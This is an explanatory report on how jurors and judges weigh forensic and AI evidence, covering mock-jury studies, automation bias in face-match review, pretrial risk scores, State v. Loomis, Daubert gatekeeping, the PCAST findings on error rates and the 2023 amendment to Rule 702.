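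That relationship does not prove that good explanations change verdicts. Participants gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so some may have called it satisfying because they had already sided with the expert. To address this, the third experiment gave one group the original testimony and another the same facts from an expert who sounded less sure, was less clear and kept saying "like". The worse version lowered average satisfaction only from 6.06 to 5.67. Participants thought this expert had less expertise, but the change had no significant overall effect on verdicts. The researchers did find an indirect effect, in which a better explanation raised perceived expertise and people who perceived more expertise were more likely to convict. However, the link between perceived expertise and conviction is still a correlation.

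The experiment shows that style alone can change how expert a witness seems. All participants received the same conclusion on the same basis, so the better explanation gave them no more reason to think the DNA result was correct.

### The "CSI effect"

Prosecutors have long complained that television dramas such as *CSI* lead jurors to acquit guilty people when there is no scientific evidence. If they are right, jurors give other kinds of evidence too little weight. The National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008) reports a test of the idea by Donald Shelton, Gregg Barak and Young Kim, who surveyed 1,027 people summoned for jury service in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2006.

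In the survey, 46% of respondents expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 73% expected DNA evidence in rape cases. *CSI* viewers expected more than non-viewers. But when respondents were asked whether they would convict in 13 scenarios with different evidence, viewers differed from non-viewers in only four, without a consistent pattern. Viewers were less likely to convict in rape cases without DNA evidence, but more likely to convict in burglary and theft cases without fingerprints if the victim or another witness testified.

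Later experiments also provide little support for the CSI effect. Klentz, Winters and Chapman (2020), in *The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors*, found a limited effect on individuals, which weakened when they deliberated. In an online study of 863 people, Klentz, Hale and colleagues (2021), in *Mock Jurors' Need for Forensic Evidence*, found that some people want forensic evidence more than others and give lower ratings of guilt, but this was unrelated to how much crime drama they watched.

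Shelton and his co-authors suspect a broader "tech effect", in which everyday experience of technology leads jurors to expect more of the police, though their survey did not test this directly. The same effect would apply to AI, since jurors whose phones sort photographs by face may wonder why the police did not run a face search.

### Limits of mock-jury experiments

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and they usually see much less evidence than a real jury. Garrett and Mitchell's participants read a few sentences in which the fingerprint was almost the only evidence. This makes the fingerprint's effect easy to detect, but may exaggerate how much it would matter among several days of testimony.

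Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) note in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* that most studies use written materials. Their own study used videoed testimony. A transcript leaves out a witness's tone and manner, which may be among the strongest cues to confidence. Gittings and colleagues also excluded 152 people from their second experiment, almost a fifth of participants, for failing checks on whether they had read the materials or noticed what varied.

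In many of these experiments, people also answer alone, whereas real jurors have to agree with others. In Schweitzer's filmed trials, jurors at first gave little weight to the possibility of evidence in the defendant's favour, but by the end of deliberations it influenced them as much as the examiner's experience did. Deliberation might therefore correct some individual errors, but it could also spread a confident juror's misunderstanding.

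Ratings near the top of a scale can also hide differences between experts. The experts in the first two experiments by Gittings and colleagues scored about 6 out of 7 for satisfaction, which left little room for a better expert to score higher. A finding of "no difference" may therefore reflect only the limits of the scale. Probabilities have the same problem. For a juror who begins at even odds, likelihood ratios of 1,000 and 100,000 lead to probabilities of 99.9% and 99.999%, and few people would express that difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

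### How the same jurors might treat an AI finding

The results of these experiments should apply fairly well when a qualified expert presents an AI finding, because real jurors are then in much the same position as the mock jurors. The results are a weaker guide when a police officer reads a name off a screen, because the mock jurors always had an expert to assess.

The main danger is that jurors will give the same weight to AI findings of very different reliability. Suppose they treat any reported match as 65% to 75% likely to be right, roughly as Garrett and Mitchell's participants did. That estimate is too low for a candidate from one of the best face-recognition programs at a strict threshold, and far too high for a candidate from a search of millions of faces at a loose one. An officer could accurately say of either result that the system had returned the defendant as a match.

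Jurors are unlikely to make this distinction on their own, because it depends on the threshold, the size of the gallery and the validation of the program. Similar facts had little effect in the experiments on scientific testing and match statistics. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, found that people assume a fingerprint examiner is proficient unless they learn otherwise. If they make the same assumption about software, a party with an untested program benefits from not mentioning tests.

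Jurors may be influenced more by the witness than by the program. An analyst with twenty years' experience could make a face match more persuasive, even though the program did the comparison and the analyst's experience doesn't change its false match rate. A fluent explanation could have a similar effect. This is a particular concern with chatbots, because they can explain a wrong answer clearly and confidently, and an expert could repeat that explanation in court.

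Jurors may be less impressed by the technology itself than many lawyers fear, since its sophistication made no difference in the 2016 experiments. But those experiments did not involve modern AI, and jurors can distrust unfamiliar methods. In a study of 897 people by Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), the odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with fingerprint evidence than with a novel voice-comparison technique. For example, a difference that large would raise a 50% chance of a guilty vote to about 88%. Participants may have been right to trust voice comparison less, but jurors might be just as wary of a new program that makes fewer errors than fingerprint examiners do.

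## Do people trust a machine's finding more than a person's?

A common fear is that jurors will believe AI evidence because a computer produced it. Jawwaad Johnson, a court-research official, told Thomson Reuters that people often treat AI output as factual, which "inflates credibility across the board". Psychologists use the term algorithm appreciation when people prefer a computer's judgement to a person's, and algorithm aversion when they prefer the person's. They also study automation bias, in which people who are supposed to check a machine's output rely on it too much.

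Researchers have found examples of all three, but few have tested how jurors respond to AI evidence. The experiments closest to a trial show little difference between trust in machines and trust in people. Researchers have more evidence about people who check face matches and judges who receive risk scores.

### A bullet-matching algorithm in a mock trial

Firearms examiners compare the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on bullets and judge by eye whether two bullets came from the same gun. Statisticians have built an algorithm for the same task. It extracts a profile of the scratches from a 3D scan of each bullet, then uses machine learning to score how well the profiles match, from 0 to 1.

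*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested how 569 jury-eligible Americans react to this algorithm. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. The examiner said that the bullet matched the gun, that it did not, or that the result was inconclusive. For 259 participants, the examiner also reported the algorithm's score (0.989 for the match), and a developer explained how the algorithm worked and what its limits were.

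Participants gave similar probabilities that the gun had fired the shot, and that the defendant was guilty, whether or not they read about the algorithm. The examiner's conclusion mattered far more. After a match, 62% voted to convict, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after the examiner ruled the gun out. About 89% of participants rated the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven reliability categories, which left little room for trust to increase.

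The probability estimates had more room to rise. Participants who heard that the bullets matched but voted not to convict gave, on average, a 76% chance that the gun had fired the shot. If the algorithm and the examiner make different mistakes, their agreement is stronger evidence than the examiner's opinion alone, so some participants may have given the algorithm too little weight.

Participants also found the algorithm harder to follow. Among those who read about both methods, 81% rated their understanding of the examiner's comparison 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 61% for the algorithm. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake a score of 0.989 for a 98.9% chance that the defendant was involved, but the answers did not cluster around the scores.

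The algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment cannot show which of them jurors would believe if they disagreed, or how jurors would treat an algorithm without an examiner's support. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025) describes a plan for a more direct comparison at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, in which mock jurors would read about a trial that rests on a face-recognition match, an eyewitness or other physical evidence.

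### When a judge and an AI disagree

Two Japanese experiments compared the influence of a judge's recommendation with that of an AI's, though on sentencing rather than guilt. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked members of the public to imagine sitting on one of Japan's panels of judges and citizens. Participants learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on past cases had received the same information, but one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

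One experiment was about a woman who had strangled her husband, and the other was about a man who had killed his mother. Some participants read a version with mitigating circumstances, in which the husband had regularly beaten the woman or the mother was dying of cancer and wanted to die. The researchers expected people to side with the judge in these versions, because understanding such circumstances seems to require human feeling.

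That did not happen in either experiment. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average answer from 5.20 to 3.43 in the husband's case and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the mother's. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to find out which was more likely, treating any effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, or about half a point on the scale, as negligible. In the husband's case, the average was 0.04 points higher when the judge recommended prison than when the AI did, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out anything larger than a negligible effect. In the mother's case, the average was 0.24 points lower with the judge, a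 slight lean towards the AI, but the result was inconclusive because the true effect could have been a little over half a point.

Many participants had not read the cases carefully. In the husband's case, 948 of 1,735 people got at least one of three simple questions about the story wrong, such as whether the woman had used a knife. In the mother's case, 871 of 1,731 did. The researchers excluded these people, and Xie found no significant effect with them included either. Inattentive people tend to give the same answer whatever they are asked to read, which makes a finding of "no difference" less convincing.

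A more basic limitation is that every participant received both recommendations. People may have given the judge and the AI equal weight, or they may have ignored both and decided from the facts. The experiments therefore suggest that people do not defer to AI more than to a judge, but not that they would be appropriately cautious about an AI's factual findings.

### When an expert admits to using AI

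People may trust an expert witness less when they learn that the expert used AI. In Macy Hooper's *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student study at the University of Lynchburg, participants read about the trial of a defendant described as a psychopath and rated the expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned of the AI use.

This is weak evidence. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the drop, and asking people for their opinion again after telling them something new suggests to them that it should change. A loss of confidence also may not affect a verdict, just as an expert's doctorate did not affect verdicts in the DNA experiments by Gittings and colleagues. Still, the finding fits the experience of the expert whose use of ChatGPT worked against him at trial.

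If jurors do penalise disclosure, honest experts will lose credibility while experts who hide their use of AI keep it. Any penalty should also depend on what the AI did. An expert who used AI to correct grammar should lose no credibility, but one who let it choose the inputs to a damages calculation may deserve to lose a great deal.

People's reactions also depend on what they already think of AI. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* describes an experiment in which 1,010 people judged whether an eyewitness had identified the right person. People tend to doubt a confident witness more if she says "I remember his eyes" than if she says "I remember him". AI assistance removed this bias, but only among participants who regarded the AI as very useful. A jury may well include both kinds of people, who could draw different conclusions from the same AI finding.

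### Automation bias in people who check face matches

Police forces often say that a human reviews every face-recognition result. A jury might treat the reviewer's agreement as a second piece of evidence, but that agreement adds little if the program influenced the reviewer.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether a label attributed to a computer or a person sways people's judgments of faces. In the study, 343 volunteers in Maryland rated how sure they were that each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to a human reviewer. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about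 whether the faces matched.

The table shows how often volunteers decided that a pair showed the same person. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of that decision, which is the rate of correct matches divided by the rate of false ones.

| Label on the pair | Called two photographs of one person a match | Called two different people a match | Likelihood ratio of a volunteer's match |
|---|---|---|---|
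| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

Labeling two strangers as the same person raised volunteers' false matches from 19% to 25%. The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match.

The labels had almost the same effect whichever source the researchers named. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it was attributed to a computer and by 8.3 points when it was attributed to a person. Yet 18% of volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Surveys of trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences people.

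The likelihood ratios suggest that an untrained reviewer adds little. In the earlier example of a search through 10 million faces, each candidate had about a 5% chance of being the right person. If a reviewer like these volunteers agreed with the program about one candidate, that candidate's chance would rise to about 13%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the wrong candidates in such a search are close lookalikes.

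Poor images may make automation bias worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. This is a problem for police work because the algorithm is also more likely to be wrong when a face is blurred or half-hidden.

### Confidence scores and background information

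Real face-recognition systems usually show reviewers more than a label, and may include a similarity score and the candidate's criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both on 149 Americans. Participants compared a security-camera image of a real suspect with three people who looked similar but were presumably innocent.

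In one task, the researchers randomly gave the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the 98 looked most like the suspect, rating the resemblance 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. But the scores did not affect whom they chose as the culprit. They chose the candidate with each score about a third of the time.

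In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time and one as a military veteran. Of the 84 participants who identified someone, 51% chose the candidate with similar crimes, compared with 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the veteran. The candidates in this task were Black and those in the scoring task were white, so the results might differ because of the faces and not the type of information.

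A criminal record may lead the reviewer to see a stronger resemblance, and police may then use the same record as a separate reason to suspect the person. A fact-finder who multiplies the weight of the resemblance by the weight of the record in the odds formula counts the record twice.

Participants paid little attention in this experiment too. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, which probably made the effects look smaller. The most worrying result is that 74% of participants in the scoring task identified one of three innocent people as the culprit, and this doesn't depend on the scores or the records.

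Reviewers in real investigations may be better at this, but many are untrained. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. They also describe a 2012 study in which the order of a database's results swayed even trained fingerprint examiners. When researchers shuffled the candidates, examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

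### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Despite automation bias, people also reject a lot of good advice from machines, as Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found with 129 Americans in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

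Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and 79% with the system's help. They would have been right 92% of the time if they had always agreed with the system, so they must have rejected at least 14% of its correct decisions. But on the six pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its decision.

Whether participants changed their answer was more closely related to how sure they felt than to whether the system was right. Those who said they had been guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was correct and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt certain switched on about 7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. People were often right to defer when they were unsure, but they had no good way of spotting the system's mistakes.

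Checking the system's decision was harder in the experiment than it would be in an investigation. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, so participants could not look again once they knew the decision, as a police reviewer can. Jurors are often more like the participants, since they hear a conclusion about images they may see only briefly and are not skilled at comparing.

Participants knew the program's average accuracy, which jurors usually don't, but they still gave the program too little weight overall and too much when it was wrong.

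### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges have worked with algorithmic advice for longer than jurors have. In parts of the United States, they receive a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. These scores show how legal professionals treat a number from a machine when a real decision depends on it, although they aren't evidence that something happened, and most come from simple statistical formulas.

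Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often override them.

The best test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). At a defendant's first hearing, a judge chose between release on a promise to return and cash bail. For each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, along with its recommendation.

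Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, so seeing it changed roughly one decision in eighteen. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%, although the tool recommended it for about 36%.

It is hard to tell whether judges were wrong to override the score, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The random assignment let the researchers compare error rates without knowing this for each defendant. They found that seeing the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and that always following the tool would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime. The judges' overrides in this trial therefore showed good judgement, though they could be mistaken for algorithm aversion.

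The tools' modest accuracy helps explain this. According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, on which a coin toss would score 0.5. The score can be read as the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffends than to one who does not.

Judges can also disagree with a score because they care about something it doesn't measure. Virginia was the first state to include risk assessment in its sentencing guidelines, to steer low-risk drug and property offenders away from prison, according to *Judging Risk* by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges responded to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores led to no detectable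 improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, were lenient towards young defendants, and seemed to use the scores less over time. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises their scores, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy.

### The warnings required by State v. Loomis

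Wisconsin's highest court has told judges to be careful with risk scores. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him considered his scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS. Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge the scores' accuracy.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that contains a score, including that:

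- the company treats the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs different factors
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- someone must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change

These are all good reasons to trust a score less, but a judge cannot learn from them how often people with a high score reoffend, or which defendants' scores are most likely to be wrong. Because the same text accompanies every score, it is more likely to make judges sceptical of all scores than to help them tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. The Dane County trial used a different tool, but it suggests that at least some Wisconsin judges were already willing to override a score.

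### When people prefer the algorithm, and when they prefer the person

Much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from differences in the tasks they use. Xie summarises the research as showing that people tend to favour algorithms for tasks that appear objective or statistical, and humans for tasks that call for empathy, moral sensitivity or tolerance for error. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also affects how much people rely on it.

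Studies that Watamura and colleagues review broadly fit this pattern. In one survey, 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters. But people in another study trusted a human judge more than an algorithm with a divorce, and participants in a third thought a human judge's decisions on consumer disputes, bail and sentencing were fairer than a robot's. The preference for people may weaken if the machine seems humane, since a robot judge that expressed empathy for the defendant was trusted as much as a human one.

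If this pattern holds in court, jurors should be fairly open to AI evidence about faces, voices or DNA, because these look like technical questions with right answers. They may be more resistant when an expert uses AI to form an opinion about someone's mental state or motives. Neither reaction is a reliable guide to accuracy, since a program can be very good at a task that seems to need human understanding and poor at one that looks objective.

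Attitudes may also have changed over time. Howard and colleagues tested their volunteers in May 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Watamura and colleagues suggest that familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT may have reduced aversion to AI by the time they ran their experiments in December 2023. Results from either date may not predict how a jury would respond in 2026.

An opposing lawyer who shows jurors one striking error, such as a match between two people who look nothing alike, may turn them against even a program that makes one false match in 10,000. The lawyer who called the witness could respond with the full test results, but these may not restore jurors' trust. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study knew their system's success rate and still rejected many of its correct answers.

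## Do judges keep unreliable expert evidence from juries?

People often fail to notice when a program is wrong, so the judge's decision about whether a jury hears its finding matters a great deal. American federal judges have had a duty to exclude unreliable expert evidence since 1993, and their record with human experts is the best available guide to how they will treat AI. They have excluded such evidence mainly in civil lawsuits. In criminal trials they have usually admitted forensic evidence, even after leading scientists warned that much of it had never been properly tested.

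### What judges understand about testing and error

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 American state judges about the Daubert factors. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. As Cheng and Yoon (2005) note in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, the judges said the most useful factor was general acceptance, which is the old Frye test.

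Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges can recognise a flawed study. They gave judges descriptions of an expert's psychological research, varying whether the study was sound and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. About 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor peer review affected their decisions.

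Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did, and were less impressed by a study with a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The researchers did not decide who received training, so these judges may have been better at science to begin with.

Judges also rely on lawyers to point out flaws. When Kovera and McAuliff gave attorneys a similar test in 2009, the soundness of the study did not affect whether the attorneys would ask the judge to exclude it.

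### Does a stricter rule make a difference?

If many judges don't understand the Daubert factors, a state that replaces Frye with Daubert may see little change. Cheng and Yoon tested this with data on where companies chose to fight lawsuits. A company sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, where judges apply Daubert. If companies think Daubert is tougher on the other side's experts, they should move more cases out of Frye states, and fewer once a state adopts Daubert.

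Researchers compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000 and concluded that the choice between the Daubert and Frye tests makes no practical difference. Adopting Daubert changed the share of injury and other tort cases that companies moved to federal court by only 0.005 percentage points. But the margin of error was about 0.17 points either way, and companies moved about 0.7% of cases in a typical state, so the study could not rule out a rise or fall of about a quarter in that share.

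*The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) used the same method on about 4 million cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Companies moved more cases out of Frye states after federal courts adopted Daubert, and fewer after a state adopted it. Jurs and DeVito also argue that the earlier study miscounted the cases. Their result is evidence that companies' lawyers believe Daubert is stricter, but it does not quite show that judges apply it more strictly.

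Neither study covers criminal cases. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup et al., 2002) analysed 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1999. According to Cheng and Yoon's summary, adopting Daubert had no significant effect on how often courts admitted expert evidence. Judges wrote more about reliability but said little about Daubert's new factors, such as error rates. Appealed cases are not representative of all trials, but courts usually explain their reasoning most fully on appeal.

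### The 2009 and 2016 reports on forensic science

Two groups of experts later gave judges strong grounds for limiting forensic testimony. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) sets out their findings. The National Research Council began its review in 2006, after DNA tests had cleared people juries had convicted on misleading forensic evidence and the FBI had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield.

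The council concluded in 2009 that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to consistently link a trace to one person or source. It found too few studies of examiners' accuracy, little data on how common particular features are, and no good measures of error. Examiners rarely learned of their mistakes, so long experience did little to ensure accuracy.

Some examiners claimed to make no mistakes. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2019) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, about a firearms examiner who proposed in 2008 to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. When Rakoff asked for the error rate of the examiner's method, the examiner said it was zero.

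In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) explained how to measure error rates. Nobody can inspect an examiner's judgement directly, so researchers should run a "black box" study, giving examiners samples whose true source is known and counting the mistakes. The same approach works for an AI program. Among the non-DNA methods it reviewed, PCAST found enough support only for fingerprint comparison, with caveats. It found too little evidence for bite marks, firearms, handwriting, footwear, microscopic hair comparison and some complex DNA mixtures.

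The firearms studies show how a reported error rate can mislead a judge. In many of them, the right gun was always among the choices, which made the task easier. Testing a face search only on people who are in the gallery has the same flaw. PCAST found only one adequately designed study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. When the ammunition had not been fired from the gun, examiners reached 1,443 definite conclusions, of which 22 were false matches. That is an error rate of 1 in 66, and PCAST estimated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

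Examiners also called 735 of these comparisons inconclusive. Including them in the total lowers the error rate to about 1 in 100. PCAST objected that, counted this way, a method that gave 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests would seem to have an error rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. Researchers still disagree about how to count inconclusive results. The same question will arise for any AI program that can decline to answer.

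By the odds formula, an error rate of 1 in 46 limits the likelihood ratio of a firearms match to about 46. That would raise a 50% chance that the defendant's gun fired the bullet to 98%, but if the odds were 1 to 100 before the match, the probability would rise to only 32%. Firearms evidence can therefore be useful without justifying an examiner's certainty.

The National District Attorneys Association replied that PCAST's members were not firearms examiners and had chosen their criteria arbitrarily. It also suggested that methods based on experience do not need such studies. PCAST answered that none of its critics had proposed another way to show that these methods work. The Justice Department also disputed the report, but has told its own experts to stop claiming zero error or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". That policy does not bind the state and local examiners who testify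 in many trials.

### How courts responded

American courts have routinely admitted fingerprint testimony since an Illinois ruling in 1911. In 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia barred experts from testifying that two sets of prints matched, then reversed his decision when prosecutors asked him to reconsider. According to the National Academies, most courts since 2016 have admitted fingerprint comparisons and left juries to decide how much weight to give criticisms of the method.

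A few judges have looked more closely at how an examiner applied the method. In *State v. McPhaul* (2017), a North Carolina appeals court held that a trial judge should not have let a fingerprint examiner declare a match. She cited her training, her experience and her examination of the details of each print, but did not show how those details led to her conclusion. The same objection applies to an expert who can't explain why an AI program reported a match.

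Some judges have admitted testimony from firearms examiners but limited its wording. In 2019 a federal judge in New York did not allow an examiner to call the evidence a "match". A judge in Washington, D.C. let another examiner say only that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source.

Bite-mark comparison has lost scientific support and is gradually disappearing from court, but prosecutors still sometimes offer it. Judges will keep seeing it for years when prisoners challenge old convictions.

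### Abruquah v. State

The clearest exception to this pattern came from Maryland, whose courts had switched from Frye to Daubert in 2020. At Kobina Abruquah's murder trial, an examiner testified without caveats that bullets from the scene came from a gun Abruquah had acknowledged was his. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland voted 4–3 to reverse his conviction and order a new trial. The majority considered the scientific criticisms and held that the trial judge should not have allowed such a definite conclusion.

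The majority in that ruling did not question that firearms identification is generally reliable, according to Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials*. Conduit Street's *Maryland Supreme Court Rules on Expert Witnesses Testifying in Cases Involving Firearms* (2023) explains that examiners can still testify that the marks on a bullet are "consistent" or "inconsistent" with those from a particular gun. In 2025 a Maryland appeals court also approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

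The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) objected that the court had minimised the role of jurors and given vague guidance on what counts as "unqualified" testimony. The first objection depends on jurors being able to discount an overconfident expert, and the mock-jury experiments give little reason to expect that they can.

The permitted wording may not help jurors much either, since "consistent with" was one of the phrases that mock jurors overrated in the bite-mark experiment. Judges could instead make examiners concede that the bullet might have come from another gun, since a similar concession worked in Garrett and Mitchell's fingerprint study. A judge who wanted jurors to weigh the evidence according to its reliability would also require the examiner to state the error rate, as PCAST recommended.

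### Why judges admit doubtful evidence

Precedent partly explains this. Trial judges have to follow higher courts, and several federal appeals courts have held that judges do not always need a hearing before admitting fingerprint evidence. Following precedent treats similar defendants alike and saves judges from re-examining a whole science in every trial. But many of the rulings they rely on came before anyone had measured examiners' errors.

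Judges also depend on what the two sides present. If the defence cannot afford an expert, the judge may hear about the method only from the examiner who uses it. Gatekeeping can work against the defence. Appeals courts have upheld decisions to exclude law professors who had written extensively about handwriting comparison, because they were not scientists.

Many judges also trust cross-examination to expose weak evidence. A federal judge in Vermont reasoned in 2016 that the critical reports had made this easier, because lawyers could now question fingerprint examiners about error rates as they could not 30 years earlier. In 2019 Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, thought fingerprint analysis was probably better than the alternatives, such as eyewitnesses and "grainy" photographs.

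Easterbrook's comparison is the strongest argument for admission, because excluding useful evidence can leave jurors to rely on something worse. It would also favour admitting a well-tested face-recognition match over a stranger's memory of a face. But the argument holds only if jurors learn how often the method fails, and in the experiments on scientific testing, that information made little difference to them.

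### Civil and criminal cases

Rule 702 is the same in civil and criminal cases, but judges seem to apply it differently in each. *A Tale of Two Dauberts* (2020) cites the law professor Erica Beecher-Monas, who argues that practice differs even though both kinds of case need accurate facts and have the same reliability threshold.

Cheng and Yoon write that Daubert has greatly helped companies defend themselves against injury lawsuits in federal court. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's scientific expert, the company can often win without a trial. Judges and attorneys have reported closer scrutiny of experts since 1993, and an analysis of 399 federal opinions found the same trend. The study of appeals suggests that Daubert changed much less in criminal cases.

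Money probably explains much of the difference. A drug company can pay for several experts and a long hearing, while many criminal defendants rely on a public defender with a limited budget. Judges may also hesitate to exclude fingerprint evidence because doing so may let a guilty person go free, while excluding a plaintiff's expert may leave one person without compensation.

If the pattern holds for AI, judges will examine an AI damages calculation in a patent dispute more carefully than a face match in a robbery trial, even though a mistake in the robbery trial could send someone to prison.

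### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

Federal rule-makers tried to make gatekeeping stricter in December 2023 by adding the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702. The change took six years of work, according to the committee's reporter in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), although the standard was not new.

According to the committee's note, forensic experts should avoid claiming to be 100% certain when a method is subjective, and the judge should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible. This guidance would suit AI evidence well, since software is often easier to test on thousands of known cases than a human examiner.

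The first evidence on the amendment's effect comes from *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025), which compared rulings on experts in 2022 and 2024 in the four most popular federal districts for patent cases. It found a "fairly limited effect". Some judges did not mention the change, and most of those who did still left disputes about experts to the jury.

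A review by the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, shows that trial judges have disagreed about how much the amendment changed. A judge in Illinois recognised that it was meant to correct the habit of treating reliability as a question of weight for the jury. A judge in Missouri, applying the amended rule in January 2024, still thought the rule should "favor admission over exclusion" because the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Missouri, had previously said so.

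Appeals courts have since moved further toward strict gatekeeping. *Supplement to Amended Rule 702 in 2025*, from the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, counts ten federal circuits that arguably apply the rule as its drafters intended, and lists the Eighth Circuit among the strictest. Both groups favour strict gatekeeping, so they may overstate how strict the rulings are. The patent study also covers only civil cases, and the amendment will be tested by whether judges begin to exclude or limit the prosecution's forensic experts.

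### Training judges to assess AI

Practice alone may not make judges better at screening experts. The consulting firm CRA collected 1,314 rulings on patent-damages experts from 2015 to 2024. Five judges made about a third of them, and the other 232 averaged fewer than four each, yet the two groups excluded experts at similar rates. Those rates do not show whether either group excluded the right experts.

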